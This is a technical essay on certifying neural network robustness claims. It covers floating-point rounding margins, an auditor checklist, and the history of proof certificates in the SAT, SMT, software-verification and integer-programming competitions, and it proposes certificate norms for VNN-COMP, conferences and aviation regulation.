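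Rounding is therefore a minor concern for a normally trained network from a trusted supplier. It is a serious concern if the supplier could benefit from a false claim, because the user cannot detect the problem from the test accuracy or the certificate.

### Certifying a margin larger than the rounding error

The simplest remedy is to prove that the correct class wins by more than rounding could ever change the scores. For a sum of n products wᵢxᵢ, Murray uses a standard bound that holds for any order of the terms:

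|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ · Σ|wᵢxᵢ|, where γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

For 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻²⁴. The bound also has a term for results extremely close to zero, but that term is negligible in this example. The bound holds provided that no number becomes too large for the format.

Suppose a network has 784 inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons, and no biases. The absolute values of its weights add up to at most 20 for each hidden neuron and at most 5 for each output.

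1. For a hidden neuron, n = 784 and γ is about 0.0000467, so the error is less than 0.00094. The ReLU doesn't round and can't increase the error.
2. Each output inherits an error of at most 5 × 0.00094 = 0.0047 from the hidden layer. Its own sum has 100 terms and adds less than 0.0006, for a total of 0.0053.
3. The difference between two scores is therefore off by at most 0.0106.

The user can now change the query to test whether another class's score can come within 0.0106 of the correct class's score, rather than whether it can equal or exceed it. If the answer is UNSAT, the correct class also wins on the device. The certificate format and the checker stay the same, but somebody has to prove the 0.0106 figure, and that proof becomes part of the claim.

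This method also exposes the backdoors. For the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the bound on the rounding error is about 6, while the result that controls the backdoor is 1. With the large margin this requires, the query is no longer UNSAT.

Verifying robustness for a slightly larger ε than the one claimed does not guarantee that the deployed network is robust. Jia and Rinard warn against this, using the example of verifying for 0.1 and claiming robustness for 0.09999. Rounding changes the network's scores, and without a bound on that change, nobody knows how much larger the verified ε would need to be.

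How much a margin reduces the share of images certified as robust depends on the network. Murray's certifier starts from the scores the device computes for the original image, so it subtracts two bounds on rounding error, one for that image and one for the changed image. With these margins, the certified share fell from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have more pixels, so their rounding bounds are large compared with the small changes that the certifier has to cover. Running the network again in 64-bit arithmetic, and measuring the actual difference between the two runs at each image, raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. With 16-bit arithmetic, the margins were so large that the certifier accepted no images.

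The bound assumes that the library computes each sum directly from its products. Winograd convolution doesn't, so it needs a separate analysis. Murray proved the theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program.

### Changing the model or the device

A verifier can instead model the rounding by reasoning about the floating-point program. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues wrote 912 small verification problems in C, which specifies the calculation in much more detail than an ONNX file does. They ran eight general software verifiers on these problems. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and an incorrect one on 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. Most tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

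Specialized tools do better, but accounting for every rounding step weakens their bounds. In Murray's comparison, GPUPoly could verify between 41% and 74% of the images for four networks when he ignored 32-bit rounding, but at most 0.02% in its own 32-bit mode, which accounts for rounding. A certificate for this kind of reasoning would need rules for rounding, which the Marabou and PICID formats lack. TorchLean's 32-bit arithmetic could support such proofs, though very slowly.

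Quantized networks store weights and neuron outputs as small integers. Adding integers is exact in any order as long as the total fits. For example, 784 products of numbers between −127 and 127 add up to at most 12,645,136, which fits in a 32-bit integer. Jia and Rinard suggest a similar method for floating-point hardware. If every exact result is a multiple of some step, and the step is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding the computed result to the nearest multiple removes the error.

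If the deployed network is quantized, the certificate must be about the quantized network, since quantizing changes the function. Most quantized networks also round between layers, which adds jumps that a ReLU certificate doesn't cover. A verifier could relax each rounding step with the inequalities v − 1/2 ≤ r ≤ v + 1/2, where r is v rounded to the nearest integer, but this loosens the bounds. Sound and complete verifiers exist for binarized networks, an extreme case in which weights and neuron outputs take only two values. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for quantized networks than for ordinary ones.

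A deployer can use a library that always adds numbers in the same order. According to *TAO*, such libraries are slower and take more engineering effort. A fixed order makes tests repeatable, and Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation is sound for the device if it uses the device's order, precision and rounding rules. But a fixed order doesn't make an exact-arithmetic certificate apply to the device, because the device still rounds.

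The 2026 verification competition ran every counterexample on an ordinary processor with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks. Ladner and colleagues point out that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle whether an input very close to the boundary is also a violation in other environments.

For a network with 32-bit weights and ordinary layers, a margin is usually the best choice because it needs no new verifier and doesn't depend on the order of arithmetic operations. Quantization makes more sense for a device that would run an integer network anyway.

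### A checklist for auditors

An auditor who has an accepted certificate should still check the following:

1. **The weights.** Compute the hash of the deployed network file and compare it with the hash in the claim. If the deployment software converts the file, the hashes won't match, so compare the weights themselves. A conversion that merges layers or shortens weights to 16 bits creates a different network, which needs its own certificate. Unusually large weights or biases deserve an explanation.
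2. **The input preprocessing.** Find out what happens to an image between the camera and the network. If the software divides pixel values by 0.25, a certificate for changes of 0.01 at the network's input covers changes of only 0.0025 in the original pixels. Resizing and compression can also turn a small change in the camera image into a change outside the certified region.
3. **The inference library and hardware.** Record the library version, processor, precision, batch size and convolution method. Ask for the bound on rounding error, and confirm that it applies to this setup and is smaller than the certified margin. Repeat this check after every software update.
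4. **The property.** Read the property in its original form and compare it with what the user needs. Robustness on a hundred test images doesn't guarantee anything about the next image, and a network can be robust while giving the wrong answer. Check that ε is large enough to cover the disturbances expected in use, and that the rest of the system uses the network's output in the way the property assumes.

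## How other solver communities came to require certificates

An auditor can only check a certificate that the supplier provides, and most neural network verifiers don't produce any. SAT solvers, such as the one inside PICID, were in a similar position until 2013, when the annual SAT Competition stopped crediting UNSAT answers that lacked a proof in some tracks. Software verifiers later became subject to a partial version of that rule, but certificates for SMT and mixed-integer solvers are still voluntary.

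### SAT solving

The SAT Competition introduced an optional category for certified UNSAT answers in 2005, according to *Determinism in the Certification of UNSAT Proofs* (2017). The category was still experimental in 2011, with no prizes or official ranking, and the organizers were still looking for people to submit checkers (Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel, *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition*, 2011). Solvers in the main track didn't have to prove UNSAT answers. The organizers disqualified a solver that reported UNSAT on a formula known to have a solution, but an UNSAT answer that nobody could refute counted in full, as it still does in VNN-COMP.

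In 2013 the organizers required proofs from single-engine solvers in the sequential UNSAT tracks. They accepted three formats, one based on resolution and two on a method called reverse unit propagation (RUP). A RUP proof is a list of clauses ending with the empty clause, and the checker tests each one by assuming that it is false and looking for a contradiction. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013) has an example with eight clauses and four variables, here called a, b, c and d. Three of the clauses are:

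- a or b or not c
- a or c or d
- b or c or not d

The first line of the proof is "a or b". The checker tests it by assuming that a and b are both false. The first clause then makes c false, the second makes d true, and the third makes d false. This contradiction means that "a or b" must hold, so the checker adds it to the formula. The remaining lines are "a", "b" and the empty clause.

Most SAT solvers already derive such clauses as they search, so they only need to write them to a file. The organizers estimated that this typically takes ten lines of code. A resolution proof also has to list which earlier clauses produce each new one. This makes the proof fast to check, but the organizers warned that support for resolution proofs was hard to add to a solver and that the proofs could exceed the 100-gigabyte disk space limit.

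SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) reports that every entrant in 2013 chose a RUP-based format. The organizers therefore accepted only one format the next year, DRAT, which extends RUP in two ways. The solver can tell the checker to delete clauses it no longer needs, which speeds up the check. It can also add some clauses that don't follow from the formula, if a quick test shows they can't remove the formula's last solution. For example, if swapping a and b leaves the formula unchanged, the solver can exclude the case where a is true and b is false, because any such solution has a counterpart where a is false and b is true.

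*The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) gives four design goals: proofs should be easy to write, compact, efficient to check, and able to cover every technique that leading solvers use. The last goal matters because developers would have to choose between speed and proofs if the format excluded a successful technique.

#### The main track and its limits

By 2016 the rule covered the main track, which had replaced the separate tracks for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. An UNSAT answer counted there only if the checker DRAT-trim accepted its proof (Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo, 2017, *SAT Competition 2016*). The other tracks didn't require proofs. BreakIDCOMiniSatPS, a solver that exploits symmetries but couldn't write proofs, entered only the No-Limits track. It won by solving 178 of 350 problems, 16 more than the runner-up. The obstacle was the solver's code, since the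 DRAT format can express symmetry arguments.

In 2020 a solver had 5,000 seconds per formula, and the checker, DRAT-trim, had 45,000 seconds per proof. If DRAT-trim didn't finish in that time, the answer didn't count, so developers had a reason to keep their proofs checkable. File size was also a problem. A few runs in 2014 produced proofs of more than 100 gigabytes, and SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) describes a binary version of DRAT that takes about a third of the space.

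DRAT-trim isn't formally verified, so the organizers added a second check. A DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that lead to each contradiction. LRAT proofs name those clauses, so an LRAT checker doesn't have to search and is easier to prove correct. In 2020 the organizers used DRAT-trim to convert each proof to LRAT, then checked the result with cake_lpr, a formally verified checker. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that cake_lpr sometimes ran out of resources but never rejected a proof that DRAT-trim had accepted.

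This division of labor keeps the solver's job easy and the final checker simple, but the conversion takes a lot of computation because it has to recover information that the solver had and didn't record. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021) proposes FRAT, a format in which a solver can record some of that information.

Sharing a format doesn't guarantee that everyone follows the same specification. *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken* (Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo, 2020) found that a large fraction of proofs from a then-recent competition did not respect the DRAT standard. Contrary to the standard, popular checkers ignored deletions of clauses that contain a single literal, and solver developers had come to rely on this.

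#### What happened to wrong answers

Of the 64 solver configurations submitted to the main track in 2020, the organizers moved four to the No-Limits track for invalid proofs. They disqualified six others for reporting SAT with an assignment that didn't satisfy the formula, and none for a refuted UNSAT answer. In the parallel track, where proofs weren't required, they disqualified three of 14 configurations for wrong answers, but Froleyks and colleagues don't say whether those answers were SAT or UNSAT.

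We can't tell from these numbers whether the rule made solvers more reliable. The two tracks had different solvers, and a fair comparison would also need error counts from before 2013. But under the rule, a bug that produced a false UNSAT answer could no longer earn a developer credit just because other solvers had failed to find the solution.

The penalty for an invalid proof has since become harsher. In 2020, a solver with an invalid proof could still compete in the No-Limits track. The SAT Competition's 2024 disqualification rule covered false UNSAT answers and incorrect assignments but didn't mention invalid proofs. Under the 2026 *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, an incorrect proof also leads to disqualification.

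SAT Competition's *Output Format* explains that entrants can now choose between several proof formats, each with its own chain of verified checkers. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* that checking a proof takes about as long as solving the problem, although LRAT proofs are much faster to check. That year the competition moved from computers with 128 gigabytes of memory to computers with 30, and some large proofs caused problems for the checkers.

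### Software verification

A software verifier decides whether a program can violate a property, such as never reading memory it hasn't reserved. At SV-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, verifiers support their answers with files called witnesses, which separate programs called validators check. A violation witness describes a path to the error. A correctness witness contains hints for a proof, usually statements that remain true throughout a loop. For example, if a loop starts with x = 0 and repeatedly adds 2 to x, the hint "x is even" helps prove that x is never 7.

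Like APTPchecker, the validator has to complete the proof itself, so it may need much of the machinery of a verifier.

Verifiers began writing violation witnesses in a common format for SV-COMP 2015, and correctness witnesses followed. Since 2021, a result has earned points only if at least one validator confirms it, wherever the competition applies validation. According to Beyer and Strejček (2025), a correct and confirmed claim that a program is safe earns 2 points, and a wrong one loses 32. A correct and confirmed error report earns 1 point, and a false alarm loses 16.

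The rule still has large gaps. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition tested 61 verifiers and 16 validators for C programs, and that the validators analyzed 229,118 witnesses. But the competition didn't support correctness witnesses, which back a verifier's claim that a program is safe, for memory safety, data races, or some categories involving arrays, floating-point numbers and dynamic memory.

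Confirmation is also weaker evidence than an accepted DRAT proof. Beyer and Strejček studied witnesses from 40 tools in the 2022 competition and found that many validators sometimes confirmed invalid ones. There are too many witnesses to inspect by hand, so in 2025 the organizers used a vote among validators to decide which were valid. The vote can be wrong if several validators share a mistake. In 2026 the competition also cut the time for validating a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5, while the SAT Competition gives its checkers nine times as long as its solvers.

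### SMT solving

SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, encouraged proofs from its first year, 2005. It promised recognition, but no other award, to entrants whose solvers produced proofs that a very simple algorithm could check. Proofs were optional, and the organizers planned to test only relatively small formulas.

*Proof Validation Track for SMT-COMP* (Hoenicke, July 2021) proposed a track with one simple proof format and a minimal set of rules. Every solver would have to translate its reasoning into those rules. Even proving that "a or b" equals "b or a" would take eight axioms and seven resolution steps, although a program could generate them.

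Other developers objected that this put too much work on the solvers. Hans-Jörg Schurr had spent two weeks trying to stop the solver veriT from treating "a = b" and "b = a" as the same formula, and had given up. Simon Cruanes argued that formats should be easy for solvers to write, as DRAT is, even if they are harder to check. Hoenicke replied that a checker with the same components as a solver might reuse the solver's code and contain the same bugs.

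As a compromise, Hoenicke suggested letting solvers leave some steps unproven. But these holes made the proofs hard to compare. Most metrics would rank a proof with hundreds of trivial holes below one with a single hole that assumes the whole result, even though the first could be much better.

The outcome was an exhibition track in 2022 and 2023. Each team brought its own proof format and checker, so its proofs didn't have to pass another team's checker, and they could contain holes. SMT-COMP's rules set a combined limit of 20 minutes for solving and checking, and the track had no winner. SMT-COMP's *QF_UF (Proof Exhibition Track)* (2023) credits a version of the solver cvc5 with 1,051 of 1,090 problems in one logic, and its *QF_LIA (Proof Exhibition Track)* (2023) credits SMTInterpol with 1,156 of 1,208 in another.

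The track was gone by 2025. For 2026, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) lists five tracks. One checks the solutions behind SAT answers, but none checks proofs of UNSAT answers.

SMT proofs are harder to standardize because the solvers reason about arithmetic, arrays and other subjects, and each solver rewrites formulas in its own way before the search. Z3's *Proofs for SMT* reports that the older proof code in Z3, a widely used solver, runs through many parts of the program, and that the proof is lost if a developer forgets to extend this code when adding a feature. CHC-COMP, a competition for a related kind of logic solver, also put off proof checking in 2025 because its organizer wasn't confident enough to propose a common format.

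### Mixed-integer programming

*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced VIPR, a simple certificate format for mixed-integer solvers. A VIPR certificate is a list of statements that a checker can confirm one by one. The paper modeled this approach on SAT proofs, provided a checker in C++, and added certificate output to a version of the solver SCIP that calculates with exact fractions.

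*Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) lists the three kinds of step that VIPR allows:

- adding multiples of constraints together
- combining the results of two cases that cover every possibility, such as x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1
- rounding down the right-hand side of a "≤" constraint if all its variables and coefficients are whole numbers

Suppose x and y must be whole numbers and 2x + 2y = 1. Without the whole-number requirement, x = y = 1/4 is a solution. To rule out whole-number solutions, the certificate halves 2x + 2y ≤ 1 to get x + y ≤ 1/2, then rounds down to get x + y ≤ 0. It also halves −2x − 2y ≤ −1 and rounds down to get −x − y ≤ −1. Adding the two results gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false.

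In neural network verification, an exact solver could in principle refute each leaf of an APTP certificate and write a VIPR proof for it, so that users would no longer have to trust Gurobi.

Few solvers adopted this format, even though it is simple. Two years after VIPR appeared, *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) reported that most solvers produced no output that a user could use to check the result. The fast solvers calculate in floating point, so they can't produce a valid VIPR certificate just by logging what they already do. Exact SCIP avoids this problem, but the exact calculations it needs are slow, so it calls its exact linear solver as rarely as possible.

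In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023), Wood, Zhou and Wu built a checker that turns a VIPR certificate into a formula for an SMT solver. They proved in the verification tool Why3 that the translation's logic is correct, but left a verified implementation for future work.

### Which conditions seem to have mattered

Four communities are too few to isolate a cause, especially since several conditions changed together in SAT solving. The slow cases can still rule out some explanations.

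**Low overhead for the solver** is the best-supported explanation. In 2020 the SAT Competition had the same organizers, proof format and checkers for sequential and parallel solvers, but required proofs only from the sequential ones. Froleyks and colleagues wanted proofs from parallel solvers too, but knew of no efficient way to record them. This comparison is more informative than one between communities because so much else was the same. The difficulties with veriT, Z3 and exact integer programming also support this explanation.

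Ease of implementation wasn't enough, however. The 2011 rules already described RUP as a format that developers could add to existing solvers fairly easily, yet proofs stayed optional until the organizers required them. This suggests that the competition rule mattered, but it arrived together with the faster deletion format, so their effects can't be separated. SMT-COMP shows that a competition isn't sufficient, because its organizers could have required proofs but many solvers couldn't have complied.

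A single, simple format helps organizers, and the lack of one held back both SMT-COMP and CHC-COMP. But SAT solvers didn't have a single format when certificates were first required. The organizers accepted three, watched which developers chose, and then dropped the others. VIPR was simple from the start and still didn't spread widely, so a good format can't make up for heavy overhead in the solver.

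A free checker is probably necessary, since a competition can't enforce a certificate requirement without one, but it doesn't seem to be enough, because VIPR had one too. Who writes the checker may matter more. DRAT-trim was a single outside checker for every SAT solver, while SMT teams in the exhibition track supplied their own checkers.

The evidence that embarrassing errors led communities to require certificates is weak. The SAT Competition penalized wrong answers before it required proofs, but its 2011 and 2013 rules don't give a particular failure as the reason for the change. Errors alone haven't led to a requirement elsewhere. Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that rounding in a mixed-integer solver could produce false claims about neural networks, but certificates for such solvers remained voluntary.

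SAT solving also had the advantage that everyone agrees on what a formula means. SV-COMP has no such agreement for C programs, and Beyer and Strejček call formal semantics "painfully missing" for C and Java. In 2026 they added a trial category for SV-LIB, a new language with precise definitions for programs, properties and witnesses. ONNX has the same weakness as C, so a shared certificate format for neural networks would solve only part of the problem.

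## What a certificate norm for robustness claims would require

VNN-COMP would be an obvious place to require certificates from neural network verifiers, but neither of its two tracks involves them yet. Kaulen and colleagues described such a requirement as "a longer term goal" in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues repeated this in 2026 without giving a date.

### What counts as evidence now

The competition's organizers run every tool themselves. They require a violating input for a SAT verdict, but accept an UNSAT verdict without evidence unless another tool refutes it.

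A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but this penalty doesn't always deter guessing. If a tool reports UNSAT on queries it can't settle, and another tool refutes such guesses with probability p, the expected score per guess is 10(1 − p) − 150p, which is positive when p is below 1/16. For example, if a quarter of the unsettled queries have violations and other tools find a fifth of those, p is 5% and each guess earns 2 points on average.

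SobolBox, which infers UNSAT from samples, got credit for 204 UNSAT verdicts in the 2026 main track. Of these, 115 were for ACAS Xu, where it had no penalties. Under a certificate rule, SobolBox would get no credit for those 115, even though they are probably correct. Three other tools settled every ACAS Xu query, and none contradicted SobolBox.

Under the 2026 rules, two tools can also earn points for opposite answers to the same query. If a counterexample's output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it gets the full 10 points, but the counterexample doesn't refute another tool's UNSAT verdict, so that tool scores too.

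Research papers often summarize robustness as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated ε. Ladner and colleagues include figures for six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be robust. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each. Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255:

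| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |

Timeouts lower certified accuracy, and false UNSAT verdicts raise it. The wider network looks less robust, but it may only be harder to verify. If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network's certified accuracy would be 74.61%, against 72.62% for the other network.

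The certified accuracies of all six networks depend on 25,257 UNSAT verdicts from one verifier, and the report mentions no certificates for them. Anyone with the networks and the images can quickly recompute the ordinary accuracy, but recomputing the certified accuracy would require repeating the search, and the 2,994 timeouts alone would take about 35 days if run one after another. With certificates, they could skip the timeouts and check only the UNSAT verdicts.

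### Four levels of evidence

A norm could ask for more or less evidence, depending on the claim.

| Evidence | What an outsider can confirm | Who could supply it now |
|---|---|---|
| Code and logs | The verifier gives the same verdicts when run again | Almost any developer |
| List of case splits | The splits cover every case, and a mixed-integer solver refutes every leaf | Users of NeuralSAT, or of α,β-CROWN or Marabou with added output, for ReLU networks with up to a few thousand neurons |
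| Full certificate | Every recorded step of the argument is valid | Users of Marabou or PICID, for networks with up to one or two thousand neurons |
| Full certificate accepted by a proven checker | The same, without relying on unproven checking code | Users of Marabou with bound lemmas turned off, for networks with up to 137 neurons |

The sizes are those of the largest networks in published tests, and many queries about smaller networks still fail.

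Publishing code and logs is already normal in the competition. Entrants provide scripts that install and run their tools, and the organizers publish the results. In 2026 the organizers also released their evaluation platform, so outsiders can repeat the runs on their own servers. Some tools need a license for Gurobi or MATLAB, and PyRAT's source code is closed. Rerunning the same verifier will usually reproduce its bugs, but an outsider with the query files can also try a different verifier.

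A list of case splits is the easiest evidence to produce that doesn't depend on the verifier's own bound calculations. The current format records only splits on neurons, but several entrants, including PyRAT and CORA, also split the input region. Adding input splits to the format should be easy, since Marabou's certificates already allow splits on the value of a variable.

If the organizers of the 2026 competition had required full certificates, there might have been no UNSAT verdicts to score. Neither Marabou nor PICID entered, and none of the 13 ranked tools' descriptions mentions producing them.

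A proven checker is realistic today only for small networks, such as simple controllers. Nobody has published a certified accuracy for an image classifier based on certificates that a proven checker accepted for each image.

### What a claim about 10,000 images would involve

Suppose a supplier claims 94% certified accuracy on 10,000 images. That is 9,400 UNSAT claims, each needing its own certificate. At an assumed 5 megabytes each, the certificates take up 47 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. If each check takes 25 seconds, about the average for the Imandra checker, checking them all takes about 65 hours on one processor core.

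The total storage depends heavily on the size assumed for each certificate. If each of the 9,400 certificates took up 62 megabytes, the earlier estimate for the leaves of an average ACAS Xu certificate, the files would total 583 gigabytes. With ten classes, a format that can't express "or" would need nine certificates per image, for a total of 84,600. Lists of case splits would be far smaller: if each had about 630 entries, as in the earlier estimate for NeuralSAT, all 9,400 would fit in less than 100 megabytes.

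A reader who can't check everything can audit a random sample. If 1% of the 9,400 certificates were missing or invalid, a sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. So if all 300 pass, the reader can be about 95% confident that certified accuracy is at least 93%. The audit needs 1.5 gigabytes of files and about two hours of checking.

Checking a sample of certificates is good enough for an average over many images, but not for a safety property that must hold in every case. If only one certificate is invalid, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including it.

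The audit works only if the supplier doesn't know the sample in advance. The supplier could first publish hashes of the network, the property files and every certificate. At 32 bytes each, the 9,400 certificate hashes take about 300 kilobytes. Someone else then draws the sample, and the supplier has to produce files that match the published hashes. A hash doesn't show that a certificate is valid, or even that the file contains one, so the audit has to count any missing or rejected file as a failure.

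Suppliers could also provide certificates on request, which would suit a customer who cares about particular inputs. They would need to keep the original files, because rerunning a parallel search may produce a different certificate that doesn't match the hash. Storing 47 gigabytes is also probably cheaper than repeating thousands of searches.

### Randomized smoothing needs a different record

Randomized smoothing can certify networks that are too large for most verifiers, but its guarantee is statistical. The method adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network chooses that class with probability at least p > 1/2, the answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

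R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Suppose a preliminary batch suggests the class "cat", and the network then classifies all 1,000 new noisy copies as cats. If p were below 0.9931, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time. The method therefore uses p = 0.9931, which for σ = 0.5 gives R ≈ 1.23.

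This method certifies distances by sampling, so it produces no UNSAT verdict or search tree to record. Each certified distance has up to a 0.1% chance of being based on an unlucky sample, so a claim about 10,000 images could include about ten such errors on average. The supplier can make these errors rarer by setting a stricter limit on that chance, but can't eliminate them.

A useful record would contain the network, σ, the number of samples, the permitted error rate, the random seed and the number of votes for each class. A reader could use the seed to reproduce the votes, or draw new noise for an independent test. The seed should come from a source the supplier doesn't control. Otherwise, the supplier could try many seeds and publish the most favorable result.

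The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote. A product that runs the network once on the original image isn't using the certified classifier.

Similar problems affect other statistical methods. NNV and n2v, two of the tools in the 2026 competition, include methods based on conformal prediction, which uses samples to make claims that hold with a stated probability. Komendantskaya points out that verifiers with probabilistic guarantees have no proof certificates yet, and expects that producing them will require theorem provers with strong libraries for probability theory. Until such certificates exist, a paper should report statistical results separately from UNSAT verdicts.

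### The case for a norm, and the objections

The main reason for a norm is that people who report certified accuracy benefit from false UNSAT verdicts and have little reason to look for them. Certificates would let readers check the results themselves, regardless of whether a person or an AI model wrote the verifier. This is becoming more useful as AI models make verifiers such as Vibecheck easier to write.

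The fastest tools would lose the most under a certificate requirement, and results on ACAS Xu give an idea of how much. In the 2026 competition, five tools each got credit for 139 UNSAT verdicts on its 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. PICID returned only 95 UNSAT verdicts on 180 of these queries, even with 90 minutes for each. If the competition accepted only full certificates, it would stop measuring the methods that currently work best.

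Developers need certificates only for the results they publish, so they can search with the fastest method. A competition could also keep an open track for tools that can't produce certificates, as the SAT Competition did.

**Certificates exist only for small ReLU networks.** *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical approach to certification, argues that formal verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. This limit is too pessimistic for verification, since VNN-COMP's tools have settled queries about much larger networks, but it is about right for certificates. Requiring a certificate for every robustness claim could therefore push researchers towards small networks that are easy to certify but nobody would use. A norm can avoid this by allowing uncertified claims if authors label them clearly.

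Researchers have confirmed few errors, which is a reasonable objection to requiring certificates for every robustness claim. In 2026, α,β-CROWN produced 3,164 correct results and one incorrect one in the main track. If a few of the 6,604 verdicts behind a certified accuracy of 66.04% were false, most research conclusions wouldn't change.

However, a bug like the one with "or" can affect every query of a certain form, and many errors may have gone unnoticed. An audit of a few hundred certificates would probably reveal a widespread bug, and it would take much less work than checking them all. But for a safety claim about a single aircraft network, one error could cause harm, so it makes sense to ask for a full certificate.

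A certificate could create false confidence about the deployed system. A customer may see "formally certified" and assume the certificate covers the camera, the hardware and the choice of property. But a customer could make the same mistake with an UNSAT verdict that has no certificate. Robustness claims should therefore state what they cover, whether or not they come with a certificate.

Developers haven't agreed on a certificate format, but certificates can be useful before they do. A norm could accept any documented format with a free checker, then narrow the choice once developers have tried several. The switch to VNN-LIB 2.0 suggests that this community can adopt a standard quickly. In 2026, the year of its release, every benchmark in the main track had a version in the new language. Tools could fall back on version 1.0 when they didn't support a feature of 2.0, and a certificate format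 could have a similar transition period.

### What competitions and conferences could require

VNN-COMP could start by giving extra points for certificates on benchmarks with small networks, such as ACAS Xu and SAFENLP. The organizers would have to allow more time for these queries and set a time limit for each check. Time limits in the 2026 main track already added up to 132 hours per tool, and Ladner and colleagues say the cost of running every submission is high. If each check were allowed nine times as long as the search, as in the 2020 SAT Competition, the limits for checking would add up to almost 1,200 hours per tool. Checking a random sample would cost much less.

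The organizers would also have to decide, before the tools run, what happens if a checker runs out of memory or a certificate contains a hole. In 2025 they discussed how strictly to judge counterexamples while they were preparing the results (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). They published two sets of scores, and NNV and nnenum swapped places between them.

Tool developers have a lot of influence over any change. The organizers discuss the rules with participants, and a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. Optional points are therefore more likely to win support than a rule that most entrants can't meet.

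Conferences could begin by requiring authors to report the accuracy confirmed by a checker next to the usual certified accuracy. For example, if the verifier reports 94% certified accuracy and 90% of its UNSAT verdicts have valid certificates, the confirmed figure is 84.6%. Authors without certificates would report 0%. This wouldn't exclude any method, and readers could see how much of the result depends on trusting the verifier.

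### Aviation rules and the EU AI Act

Aviation already has rules for software tools that provide safety evidence. DO-178C, a standard for commercial aircraft software, requires developers to qualify any tool they use to meet the standard's objectives, according to Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable enough for its purpose. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to do this.

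The level a tool needs depends on what could go wrong. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* reproduces a table by Darren Cofer of the avionics company Rockwell Collins that lists five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. A tool that might fail to detect an error needs TQL-5. If developers also use its results to justify skipping other verification work, it needs TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of software. A neural network verifier would probably need TQL-4 for such software if its UNSAT verdicts replaced other tests.

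Another supplement, DO-333, covers formal methods. It requires evidence that the method is logically sound, as HCSS's *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (2015) explains. The Imandra soundness theorem looks like suitable evidence for a method based on Farkas vectors and case splits. But a theorem about the checking function wouldn't qualify the whole tool, because the file reader and the compiled program also need evidence.

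Qualifying a certificate checker might remove the need to qualify the verifier. Wagner and Mebsout's *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* describes two case studies with Kind 2, an open-source program that checks whether a software model can violate a requirement. One produced the documents needed to qualify Kind 2 itself. The other showed that a qualified checker could confirm Kind 2's certificates, so that Kind 2 wouldn't need qualification. A report for NASA by Wagner and Cofer also investigated this approach under DO-330.

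These were feasibility studies for conventional software, so they don't show that an aviation authority would accept the same approach for a neural network. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that developers have rarely qualified formal methods tools of any kind. APTPchecker would also be much harder to qualify than a checker that only adds and multiplies fractions. It leaves the hardest calculations to Gurobi, so an authority would probably want evidence for Gurobi as well.

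The rules for neural networks themselves are less developed. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that the European and US aviation authorities, EASA and the FAA, have issued initial guidance on future requirements for AI-based systems. EUROCAE, a European standards organization, has set up a working group with EASA on verifying and certifying neural networks, according to *Bounding the Black Box*. Developers can therefore still propose that authorities accept qualified checkers.

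Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it doesn't set a value for ε or prescribe a verification method. A supplier could offer certificates as part of its evidence, but the article doesn't require them. Technical standards that support the Act could be more specific. A customer can also ask for certificates in a contract, and the contract could name the property, the network file and the checker that has to accept the result.
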